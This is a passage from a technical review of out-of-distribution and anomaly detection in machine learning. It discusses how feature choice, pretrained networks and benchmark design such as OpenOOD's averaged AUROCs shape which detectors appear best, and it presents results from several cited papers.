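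power − false positive rate ≈ Δ² × exp(−y²/2) ÷ √(4πd)

Here y is the height of the threshold above the normal average, in standard deviations. The detector's advantage over random flagging therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For a shift of 3 standard deviations, the signal is 9:

| Attributes (d) | Noise, √(2d) | Signal ÷ noise | Power at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 85% |
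| 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 0.20 | 7.5% |

Someone who knows which attribute will shift can measure it alone and catch 85% of the anomalies, whatever the value of d.

Other rules lose power more slowly. With 1,000 attributes, flagging any input that has at least one attribute beyond ±4.05 also gives a 5% false positive rate, but it catches 19% of the anomalies. Its advantage depends on the assumption that an anomaly is concentrated in one of the attributes on our list. If the same total shift is spread evenly over all 1,000 attributes, this rule catches only 5.4%, while Bishop's rule still catches 7.5%.

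The theorem also assumes that the anomaly does not affect the added attributes. In a real network, the same anomaly may change many features at once. The signal then grows with d too, and detection improves if the signal grows faster than √d. Whether richer features help therefore depends on the anomaly.

Reiss and colleagues found both effects in a small medical dataset. They treated healthy patients as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies, and scored each patient by the distance to the most similar healthy patients. They added eight measurements one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Performance rose up to the fourth and fell with each one after. But someone without labelled cases of diabetes would not have known which four to keep.

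### Experiments with richer features

For images, Reiss and colleagues tested several pretrained networks, including DINO, which learns from photographs without labels. They chose one value of an attribute as normal, such as one facial expression, and treated all other values as anomalous. They then compared two ways of using the same features. The first scores an image by its distance to the nearest normal training images. The second is a linear classifier trained on labelled anomalies, which a real detector would not have. The table gives AUROCs for DINO:

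| Anomalous attribute | Distance to nearest neighbours | Classifier trained with anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Camera elevation | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Person's identity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

The features contain a good deal of information about expressions and beards, but the distance gives it too little weight. Pretrained networks, with their richer features, generally did better than a method trained only on the normal images, but the improvement was uneven. Detectors built on pretrained features recognised a new person almost perfectly but did little better than chance on a new expression.

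Reiss and colleagues then trained the features to distinguish the values of one chosen attribute among the normal images. In this test, one value was anomalous and all the others were normal:

| Anomalous attribute | Ordinary ImageNet features | Trained on that attribute | Trained on a different attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.879 | 0.968 | 0.671 (camera direction) |
| Person's identity | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.728 (head angle) |
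| Facial expression | 0.547 | 0.708 | 0.553 (identity) |

Choosing the right attribute improved detection in all three cases. For car models and identities, detection was much worse with the wrong attribute than with none, because the training had suppressed the differences needed to detect the anomalies.

### Why distance and uncertainty are different from novelty

Li and colleagues argue that no detector built on an ordinary classifier's features or confidence directly measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Scoring the images by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the normal data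 vary in each direction, gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Li and colleagues also tested four classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using several collections of anomalies, and separated two sources of error. In some cases, even a linear classifier trained on labelled normal images and anomalies could not reliably separate their features. A curved boundary may separate points that a flat one cannot, so the paper goes too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

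The other source of error was irrelevant features. Using the anomalies to choose which directions in feature space to keep raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the chosen directions did not transfer to other kinds of anomaly. For one network, the 32 directions that worked best for photographs of unfamiliar objects made it harder to detect textures, plants and animals. The no-free-lunch result would lead us to expect this, since selecting the useful features requires knowing the anomalies.

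Using uncertainty about the class to detect anomalies fails for a different reason. A photograph of a lamp on a desk may be normal, but a classifier can be uncertain between "lamp" and "desk" because both labels are correct. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with several valid labels had much higher uncertainty than other normal photographs. The AUROC for separating them from photographs of unfamiliar objects was only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as certain about images of striped textures as about normal images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of the anomalies on average.

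The same thing happened with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, a detector based on the model's uncertainty missed at least 92% of the examples from each of two other collections. But one of these collections, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so a user might want the model to answer its examples. In that case, accepting them would not be a failure.

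### What the proposed remedies changed

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies:

- **Combining scores.** Adding the Mahalanobis score to the classifier's confidence helped some networks detect textures. It gave no clear advantage on the other collections. If a dog and a cat have the same features, they also get the same confidence, so combining the two scores cannot separate them.
- **Outlier exposure.** They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about an additional collection of photographs. Detection improved for most collections with new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.
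- **An extra class for anomalies.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as anomalies, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Uncertainty about the weights.** They used a Bayesian approximation for the last layer of a classifier. As the training set grew, the weights became more certain and detection got worse.
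- **Scale.** Larger networks and more pretraining data generally helped. Yet for photographs of unfamiliar objects, even the largest version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO pretrained on internet-scale data, left an error of more than 5% for the linear classifier that had labelled anomalies. The best ordinary detector did worse than that classifier, and selecting features with knowledge of the anomalies closed much of the gap.

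The results show that outlier exposure and the extra class work when the training outliers resemble the later anomalies. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Calculating this probability by Bayes' rule requires a distribution for the anomalies, so their proposal still requires choosing a reference distribution.

### Naming the attributes to ignore

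The choice of features is usually implicit in how a network is trained. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) shows why this can be a problem with an example of two companies detecting anomalies in cars. One cares about driving patterns and wants to ignore the car's model, while the other cares about the model and wants to ignore driving patterns. Even if both started with the same data and the same pretrained network, neither the data nor the network would determine which company's anomalies to flag.

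In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) let the user name an attribute to ignore. They argue that this is easier than naming the relevant attributes, since anomalies are unexpected. In their example, a system looks for traffic violations, but all the taxi drivers in its training videos are women and all the bus drivers are men. An ordinary detector might flag a woman driving a bus lawfully. If the user labels each training video with the driver's gender, the system can learn to ignore gender.

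The method starts from a pretrained network and divides the normal images into groups by the attribute to ignore. It trains the network to spread the images of each group evenly over the same feature space, so that the features no longer indicate the group. A second network reconstructs each image from its features and group label, which encourages the features to keep all other information about the image. The detector then measures the distance in feature space from a new image to the nearest normal images.

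One test used images of toys from many directions, and the detector was meant to ignore the camera direction. Some combinations of toy and direction appeared only after training, but the detector should still treat them as normal. With the best competing method, these images scored as more anomalous than images of familiar combinations 87% of the time. Cohen and colleagues reduced this to 58%, where 50% would be ideal. The overall AUROC, the usual summary measure, rose only from 0.948 to 0.953, so it would not have shown most of the improvement.

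A harder test mixed photographs and sketches of shoes. The method raised the AUROC from 0.574 to 0.781, but normal shoes in an unfamiliar format still scored as more anomalous than familiar ones 71% of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such methods work less well outside synthetic or curated collections. They also assume that the ignored attribute never makes an input anomalous. A detector that ignores camera direction, for example, would miss a camera knocked out of position.

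*Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) lets the user state in words which differences should count. The method uses CLIP, a network that maps images and written descriptions into the same feature space. To capture the concept of number, it takes the features of phrases containing "zero" to "twenty" and finds the main directions in which they differ. Keeping only those directions of an image's features focuses the detector on number, and removing them makes it ignore number.

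They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The training set contained only red digits from 0 to 4, so a new digit could be anomalous because of its number, its colour or both. The table gives AUROCs for each definition:

| Instruction | If only number counts | If only colour counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.811 |
| Focus on number | 0.985 | 0.527 |
| Focus on colour | 0.512 | 1.000 |
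| Ignore number | 0.637 | 0.999 |
| Ignore colour | 0.974 | 0.602 |

The training images, the network and the distance measure were the same throughout. A green 3 is normal in the first column and an anomaly in the second, and the red digits contain no information about which is right. Yun and colleagues say that their method is not meant for users with no knowledge or preference.

### Defining anomalies by what stays constant

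The training data might still suggest which differences matter. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose that an anomaly is an input that breaks a property shared by all the training data. They prefer this definition to one based on low density because a rare input can still be normal. For example, a Norwegian Lundehund is still a normal input in a collection of dog photographs, even though it is much rarer than a German Shepherd.

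Formally, an invariant is a function g of the features that equals zero for every training example without being zero everywhere. Real data are noisy, so the detector looks for functions that stay close to zero and computes:

score(x) = sum of gₖ(x)² ÷ eₖ

Here eₖ is the average of gₖ² over the training data. A property that hardly varies has a small eₖ, so an input that violates it gets a much higher score. If the functions are restricted to weighted sums of the features plus a constant, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

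Using many features can be harmless if an anomaly shifts one of them far enough. Suppose one of 1,000 features varies so little in normal data that an anomaly moves it by 20 standard deviations. The signal is then 400 and the noise is about 45, so the anomaly stands out. A shift of 3 standard deviations would still be lost in the noise, because its signal would be only 9.

Doorenbos and colleagues compared ten methods in 73 experiments. A Mahalanobis detector using a pretrained ImageNet network had the highest average AUROC, 0.868, just ahead of the next method's 0.861. On CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, it reached 0.943, while nearest-neighbour distance with the same type of network reached 0.574. The directions in which the training data varied least were the most useful. Using a different pretrained network raised the Mahalanobis detector's overall average to 0.901, a larger gain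 than its lead over the second-best method.

Someone still has to choose the features and functions used in the definition. If we allowed every function of a single sensor reading, we could multiply together (x − xᵢ) for all the training readings xᵢ. The product is zero only at the training readings, so the detector would flag every reading not in the training data. Restricting g to weighted sums prevents this but misses other patterns. For example, points on a circle all lie at the same distance from the centre, but no weighted sum of their coordinates stays constant. *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), by the same researchers, uses a neural network to find such curved patterns. The network is designed to preserve volume so that it cannot create a false invariant by flattening the data.

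A property can also be constant by accident. All the coloured training digits are red and all are below 5, so both properties count under the definition. In the traffic videos, the fact that no woman drives a bus would also count. Doorenbos and colleagues accept that detection needs context to separate relevant properties from irrelevant ones, and they assume that the features provide this context.

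### Whether pretrained models provide a good enough shared assumption

A practical reply is that large pretrained models already reflect what people usually care about. If so, designers could use the same features across tasks without stating an assumption for each one. Hoshen reports that the AUROC on CIFAR-10 anomaly tests rose from about 0.65 to nearly 0.99 in five years, mostly because of better pretrained features. Features learned from ImageNet also worked on aerial and scientific images, which ImageNet does not contain. In another study he describes, features from a pretrained protein model separated virus proteins from human ones with an AUROC of 0.987. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally helps.

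The benefit is less general than these successes suggest. Doorenbos and colleagues consider ImageNet features adequate even for medical images, but their Mahalanobis detector averaged only 0.757 on the medical tests. In Yun and colleagues' 2025 comparison, larger CLIP networks did not reliably improve detection when the user gave no instruction. When the normal data were faces without glasses, the AUROC for detecting glasses fell from 0.830 with the smallest of three related networks to 0.810 with the next and 0.750 with the largest. On a test of bird types, it rose from 0.823 to 0.871 and then fell to 0.859. When the user named glasses as the relevant attribute, all three networks scored about 0.98.

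Newer models may well do better on all these tests, but a better model cannot determine whether a green 3 is an anomaly or produce a single ranking that suits both car companies. Pretrained features work as a shared assumption when users agree about what matters, but otherwise someone has to add an instruction.

In industry, people often know enough to choose the relevant attributes in advance. For security cameras, Hoshen and a colleague assumed that anomalies would show up in the type of object, its speed or a person's posture. Measuring these gave them the best results at the time on three popular video datasets. Hoshen regards scientific discovery as much harder, because nobody knows in advance which attribute will reveal something new.

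## What benchmarks measure when they fix the anomalies in advance

Comparing detectors requires labelled anomalies, so researchers must decide which differences count as anomalies before testing. Usually they declare one collection of images normal and several others anomalous. They then measure each detector's AUROC against each anomalous collection and rank the detectors by their average scores.

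The OpenOOD project turned this design into a public benchmark with a leaderboard. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, describe its current version, which covers 40 methods and these collections:

| Normal data | Near anomalies | Far anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 |
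| ImageNet, with 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Places365 contains images of scenes, and iNaturalist contains images of plants and animals. SSB-hard takes 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO contains 5,879 hand-checked images, and OpenImage-O is drawn from a large general collection.

"Near" anomalies are supposed to resemble the normal data more than "far" ones do. For the CIFAR collections, Zhang, Yang and colleagues judged resemblance by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they classed as near the collections that existing detectors found harder. Other researchers classify anomalies differently. Valdenegro-Toro, for example, lists iNaturalist among the near anomalies for ImageNet.

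The latest news on OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), is from June 2023, and the latest in its code repository, OpenOOD (2022), is from October 2023. Researchers still test new detectors on the benchmark, as in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

### Why an average is a guess about anomalies

Take any detector, and let h(y) be the share of normal inputs that score as more normal than an input y, counting ties as half. The AUROC against an out-distribution Q is the average of h(y) over inputs drawn from Q. Since h depends on the score and on P but not on Q, the average AUROC over m collections is:

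[AUROC(Q₁) + … + AUROC(Qₘ)] ÷ m = AUROC(Q̄), where Q̄ = (Q₁ + … + Qₘ) ÷ m

Ranking detectors by their average AUROC across anomaly collections is the same as ranking them by their AUROC against a single mixture that weights every collection equally.

The choice of collections thus supplies the assumption about anomalies that P doesn't contain. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ideal detector for the benchmark scores inputs by p/q̄, the ratio of the normal density to the mixture's density. For CIFAR-10 and the far anomalies, the mixture is equal parts digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Few people who deploy a classifier of animals and vehicles would expect to see that mixture. OpenOOD's repository also lists a chest X-ray benchmark whose far anomalies include handwritten digits.

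OpenOOD's rules keep the test anomalies out of training, so nobody can estimate the ratio p/q̄ from them directly. But researchers see the results and are more likely to develop and publish methods that do well, which favours scores that behave like p/q̄.

The same argument applies to another common measure, the share of anomalies accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, because that threshold depends only on P.

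The weights in the mixture can decide which detector wins. Suppose we test two scores on the sensor whose faults either add 3 to each reading or leave it stuck near zero. One score treats higher readings as more anomalous, and the other treats readings closer to zero as more anomalous. The table gives their AUROCs, first for each fault and then averaged over two possible benchmarks:

| Score | Shifted readings | Stuck readings | One collection of each | One shifted, three stuck |
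|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is more anomalous | 0.983 | 0.500 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| Closer to zero is more anomalous | 0.033 | 0.987 | 0.510 | 0.749 |

With one collection of each fault, the ideal ratio has an average AUROC above 0.97, because it scores both high readings and readings near zero as anomalous. Adding two more collections of stuck readings reverses the ranking of the two scores, although the scores themselves stay the same.

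Published results can flip in the same way. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports AUROCs for Swin-T, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One of the detectors is MSP (maximum softmax probability), which flags images when the network's highest class probability is low. Another is AdaSCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations before computing a score:

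| Anomalies | MSP | AdaSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.718 | 0.658 |
| NINCO | 0.817 | 0.800 |
| iNaturalist | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Textures | 0.833 | 0.869 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.858 | 0.895 |
| Average, each collection counting equally | 0.825 | 0.826 |
| Average, near and far groups counting equally | 0.815 | 0.810 |

AdaSCALE does better than MSP if each collection has the same weight, but worse if each group has the same weight. The margins are small, but they average over larger differences in both directions. Giving SSB-hard and NINCO equal weight also gives each NINCO image about eight times the weight of an SSB-hard image, because SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, is about eight times as large.

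### How much the rankings change

In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues tested established detectors on 16 pairs of normal and anomalous collections, with the same network and training procedure throughout. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when they trained the network on a tenth of the images. The results were not arbitrary, since both methods beat MSP on 14 pairs with the full training data, but no method was best on every pair.

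They also constructed two small examples to show that the reversals don't depend on details of implementation. Each has two classes of normal points in a plane, which a linear classifier separates perfectly:

- In one example, the anomalies lie far from all the normal points and far from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about normal points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0. Distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1.
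- In the other, the anomalies lie near the boundary, and a few stray normal points lie close to them. MSP has an AUROC of 1 and distance has 0.325.

With many more methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no overall winner either. The table compares ASH, which removes and rescales some of a network's activations, with the distance to the nearest training images in feature space:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
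|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

The anomalies are only part of the explanation, because the normal data and the network also differ between the two halves of the table. ASH led the main comparison on ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50 network. With Swin-T, its average AUROC on the same five anomaly collections was 0.454, which is worse than chance.

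In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) separated these influences by varying the network, the training method and the normal data. They sorted the anomalies into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the normal data in CLIP's feature space. House numbers fell into the middle group when CIFAR photographs were the normal data and into the far group when Tiny ImageNet was.

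For convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, scores based on the margin between classes did best against near anomalies, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the anomalies got further from the normal data. For vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how badly an image's features fit the main directions in which normal features vary.

The newest of these comparisons, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), tested seven detectors on 17 normal collections. The detectors are built on vision-language models such as CLIP, which match photographs to written class names. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, every detector missed more than 80% of the anomalies for at least one collection. Replacing the vision-language model while keeping the data fixed changed which detector performed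 best in 7 of 13 settings.

They trace many of the reversals to detectors' different use of two signals: how strongly an image matches its best class name, and how much stronger that match is than the matches to other names. With bird species as the normal data, a detector that used the first signal let through 2% of anomalies, while one that used only the second let through 23%. With ImageNet as the normal data, the second signal was more useful.

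Another of the seven detectors, NegLabel, compares each image with a list of words for things outside the normal classes, which is in effect a guess about the anomalies. NegLabel chose nearly the same words whatever the normal data were. Its rate of missed anomalies was 13.1 percentage points lower on ImageNet than that of a similar detector without the list, but 38.4 points higher on MNIST.

### The same photograph under different rules

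A detector can also fail one benchmark because it does what another requires. In full-spectrum detection, a detector has to flag new classes but accept the training classes even when they look different. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore add corrupted photographs, newly collected photographs, and drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes to the normal test data. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred photograph of a dog unknown, and that flagging it wastes a classifier's ability to recognise the dog.

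Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) make the opposite choice in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*. They treat corrupted versions of photographs from ImageNet's 200-class subset as the anomalies. They want to detect faults in cameras and medical imaging equipment, which may show up only as a change in image quality. Yang and colleagues call this task sensory anomaly detection and give industrial inspection and the detection of forged artworks as uses. A detector that perfectly separated clean photographs from corrupted ones would get a perfect score on this test, but the same ability would lower its score under full-spectrum rules.

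Most detectors do much worse under full-spectrum rules. With ResNet-50 and MSP, the AUROC for near anomalies falls from 0.760 to 0.608 on ImageNet-1K. Altered images make up about 53% of the enlarged normal set. Because the AUROC is also linear in the normal distribution, we can calculate that it is about 0.47 when only the altered images count as normal. Pictures of new classes therefore tend to score as slightly more normal than altered pictures of familiar classes.

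What counts as an anomaly depends on the list of classes as well as the treatment of style. A photograph of a dog breed missing from ImageNet's list is an anomaly when ImageNet supplies the normal data, but it is normal when CIFAR-10 does, because CIFAR-10 has a single class for all dogs.

### Errors in the anomaly sets

Zhang, Yang and colleagues define an out-distribution as one that places nearly all its probability where the normal distribution has practically none. They apply this definition to pairs of an image and a label, so two collections with no labels in common share no pairs, even if they share images. A photograph of a dog on a beach can be labelled "dog" in one collection and "beach" in another, but a detector receives only the image. To reduce this overlap, they removed 1,305 images from Places365 and 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tests.

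Overlap that remains lowers the scores of good detectors. If a share c of an anomaly set actually follows P, a detector with an AUROC of A against the true anomalies gets:

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c ÷ 2

If 20% of the anomaly set shows familiar objects, a perfect detector scores only 0.90. A detector could score higher if it also flagged those objects, for example because the anomaly set uses a different image format.

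*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reviews two attempts to clean up the anomalies used with ImageNet. In 2023, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found images of ImageNet classes in samples from existing anomaly sets and assembled NINCO by hand as a replacement. ImageNet-OOD, from 2024, takes new classes from the larger version of ImageNet, again with a check of every image, and aims to isolate semantic shift from changes in style. According to Li and colleagues, simple scores such as MSP still tend to match the state of the art on these more careful benchmarks. Some of the apparent progress on older collections may therefore have come from detecting differences other than new classes.

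Rozumnyi and colleagues object that both cleaned sets still come from outside the process that produced ImageNet's test images. A detector might recognise a difference in how people collected the photographs. They looked for anomalies inside ImageNet's own validation set, which contains 50,000 images and usually serves as the normal data. An earlier project had been unable to assign 2,597 of these images to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each one with the help of image search and AI models:

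| Verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| Shows an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes | 655 |
| Shows an object from one of the 1,000 classes after all | 962 |
| The annotators could not settle on a label | 980 |

The 655 images became a new anomaly set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, every tested combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of these anomalies as normal. With one strong classifier, the best detector accepted 3.8 times as large a share as on NINCO.

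This set is hard partly because it consists of images that people had already mistaken for examples of ImageNet classes, so it contains the anomalies most likely to fool a person. Whether these images count as anomalies also depends on the definition. They come from the same source as the rest of the validation set, so they are anomalies only if the class label decides, and not if an anomaly has to come from a different distribution.

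### The case for a fixed benchmark

Shared conventions are still useful even if they are partly arbitrary. Before proposing their version, Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the test collections in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. If each paper uses different anomalies, readers can't tell whether a new method is better than an old one, and researchers can choose collections that suit their method. A shared benchmark also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. In OpenOOD's first version, some classes of anomaly appeared in both training and testing, which turned part of the task into ordinary classification.

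Results on different anomalies are also related. Across methods on ImageNet-1K, AUROC for near anomalies rises roughly in proportion to AUROC for far ones, although more slowly. Many applications share the same kinds of shift, such as unfamiliar objects, so a detector that does well on several benchmark collections is a reasonable first choice for a new application with similar shifts.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer some evidence that the changes in ranking are predictable. They used eight measurements of how a classifier arranges its training data to predict a shortlist of detectors for a network type they had not used to fit the prediction. The performance gap between the shortlist and the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. The comparison favours the shortlist because only its best member counts, and a user would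 still have to pick one. The prediction also came from results on benchmark anomalies, so it can't show which detector would work against a different kind.

### Changing how benchmarks report results

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general task is too broad and recommend narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. One such setting withholds some classes of a collection during training and uses them as the anomalies, so both groups of images have the same source and format. Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider this useful for near anomalies but object that splitting a collection makes the test less realistic because each side has fewer classes. Naming a family of anomalies also doesn't determine how often each member occurs, so ranking methods on a single scale still requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

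Researchers can also test detectors on kinds of anomaly that they did not use for tuning. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) proposes a test with three datasets: one of normal data, one of anomalies for choosing the threshold and other settings, and one of different anomalies for the final measurement. The paper compares the results of 308 such combinations for each method with those of 46 ordinary tests, which used the same anomalies for tuning and measurement.

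The ordinary tests overestimated how well the methods worked, especially for a classifier trained to separate the normal data from one anomaly set. Under the three-collection test, the methods' accuracy approached chance as the images became larger and more realistic. The methods are now old, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the problem with the design persists.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines newer detectors that combine several signals from a trained classifier. Some of these detectors use anomalies to fit the weights. Researchers often check the fit on new images from the same anomaly collection. This rules out memorising particular images, but the detector may still have learned to recognise the collection. Across a series of such fits, the score on new images from the same collection rose, while the score on a collection left out of the fitting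 did not.

OpenOOD reserves separate anomalies for tuning, and their classes do not overlap with the test classes. But for ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test collections. Testing on a collection that was not used for tuning is a stricter check. Even then, researchers have to choose the collections and average over them, as Shafaei and colleagues do, so the ranking still depends on the mixture they chose.

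When a benchmark reports results separately for each collection of anomalies, readers can weight the collections themselves. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, *RankOOD* (2025) gives results for a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a network. The detector's average AUROC on the far anomalies is a poor 0.660, but that average includes an excellent 0.982 on handwritten digits and 0.423 on Places365, which is worse than chance.

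Because the AUROC is linear in the mix of anomalies, readers can reweight published results. Someone who expects 80% of anomalies to resemble Textures and 20% to resemble SSB-hard can calculate from the Swin-T results that AdaSCALE would score about 0.83 and MSP about 0.81. With the proportions reversed, MSP would lead by 0.74 to 0.70. These estimates hold only if the expected anomalies are distributed like the published collections.

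De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result across normal collections and retesting a detector whenever the normal data or the model changes. Readers who can't justify any weights for the anomaly collections can likewise use the worst result across those. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so a detector's worst AUROC over a list of anomaly collections is also its worst over every mixture of them. This guarantee covers only anomalies on the list. If the list includes even one collection that no detector can tell from normal data, such as frozen frames that look exactly like normal photographs, every detector's worst result is capped at 0.5 and the ranking becomes useless.

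### Defining the target by the model's mistakes

Guérin and co-authors, and separately Averly and Chao, ask whether the deployed model would get an input wrong, instead of whether the input is anomalous. This question has a definite answer for a given classifier and a correctly labelled image. A detector should accept a blurred image of a dog if the classifier still calls it a dog, and flag it otherwise. It should flag every image from a new class, since none of the classifier's labels can be right. The answer doesn't depend on how we record the image, as long as we convert the classifier to the new format too.

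The new target differs a great deal from the benchmark labels. ResNet-50 classifies 76% of the normal ImageNet-1K test images correctly, so a detector should now flag the other 24%. ResNet-50's accuracy is 54% on the enlarged normal set in the full-spectrum test and, by the same calculation as for the AUROC, about 35% on the altered images alone. Under full-spectrum rules, a detector must therefore accept many images that the classifier gets wrong. That may be a reasonable goal for future classifiers, but it is unsafe for someone who has to rely on this one.

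An error-based test needs a correct label for every image, including those from familiar classes. Such labels don't always exist, since annotators could not agree on 980 ImageNet photographs. The test also needs a fixed model, and the labels marking its errors have to be updated whenever engineers retrain it. For tasks with numerical answers, someone must decide how large an error counts as wrong.

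The test still needs a distribution of inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measures based on a classifier's undetected errors. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding mistakes on normal images, while other scores often did better on new classes. Which score performs best can therefore depend on the share of errors from each source. A designer can use labelled normal data to find where the classifier fails on familiar classes, but these data contain no examples of its failures on new ones.

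Viviers and colleagues criticise Averly and Chao's approach because each model then has its own criteria for rejecting data, even on the same collection. They also point out that the approach requires a good model and doesn't help someone who mainly wants to detect a change in the images. If a driving system's camera freezes on a frame that the classifier labels correctly, an error-based detector should accept that frame each time it repeats, although the car is no longer receiving information about the road.
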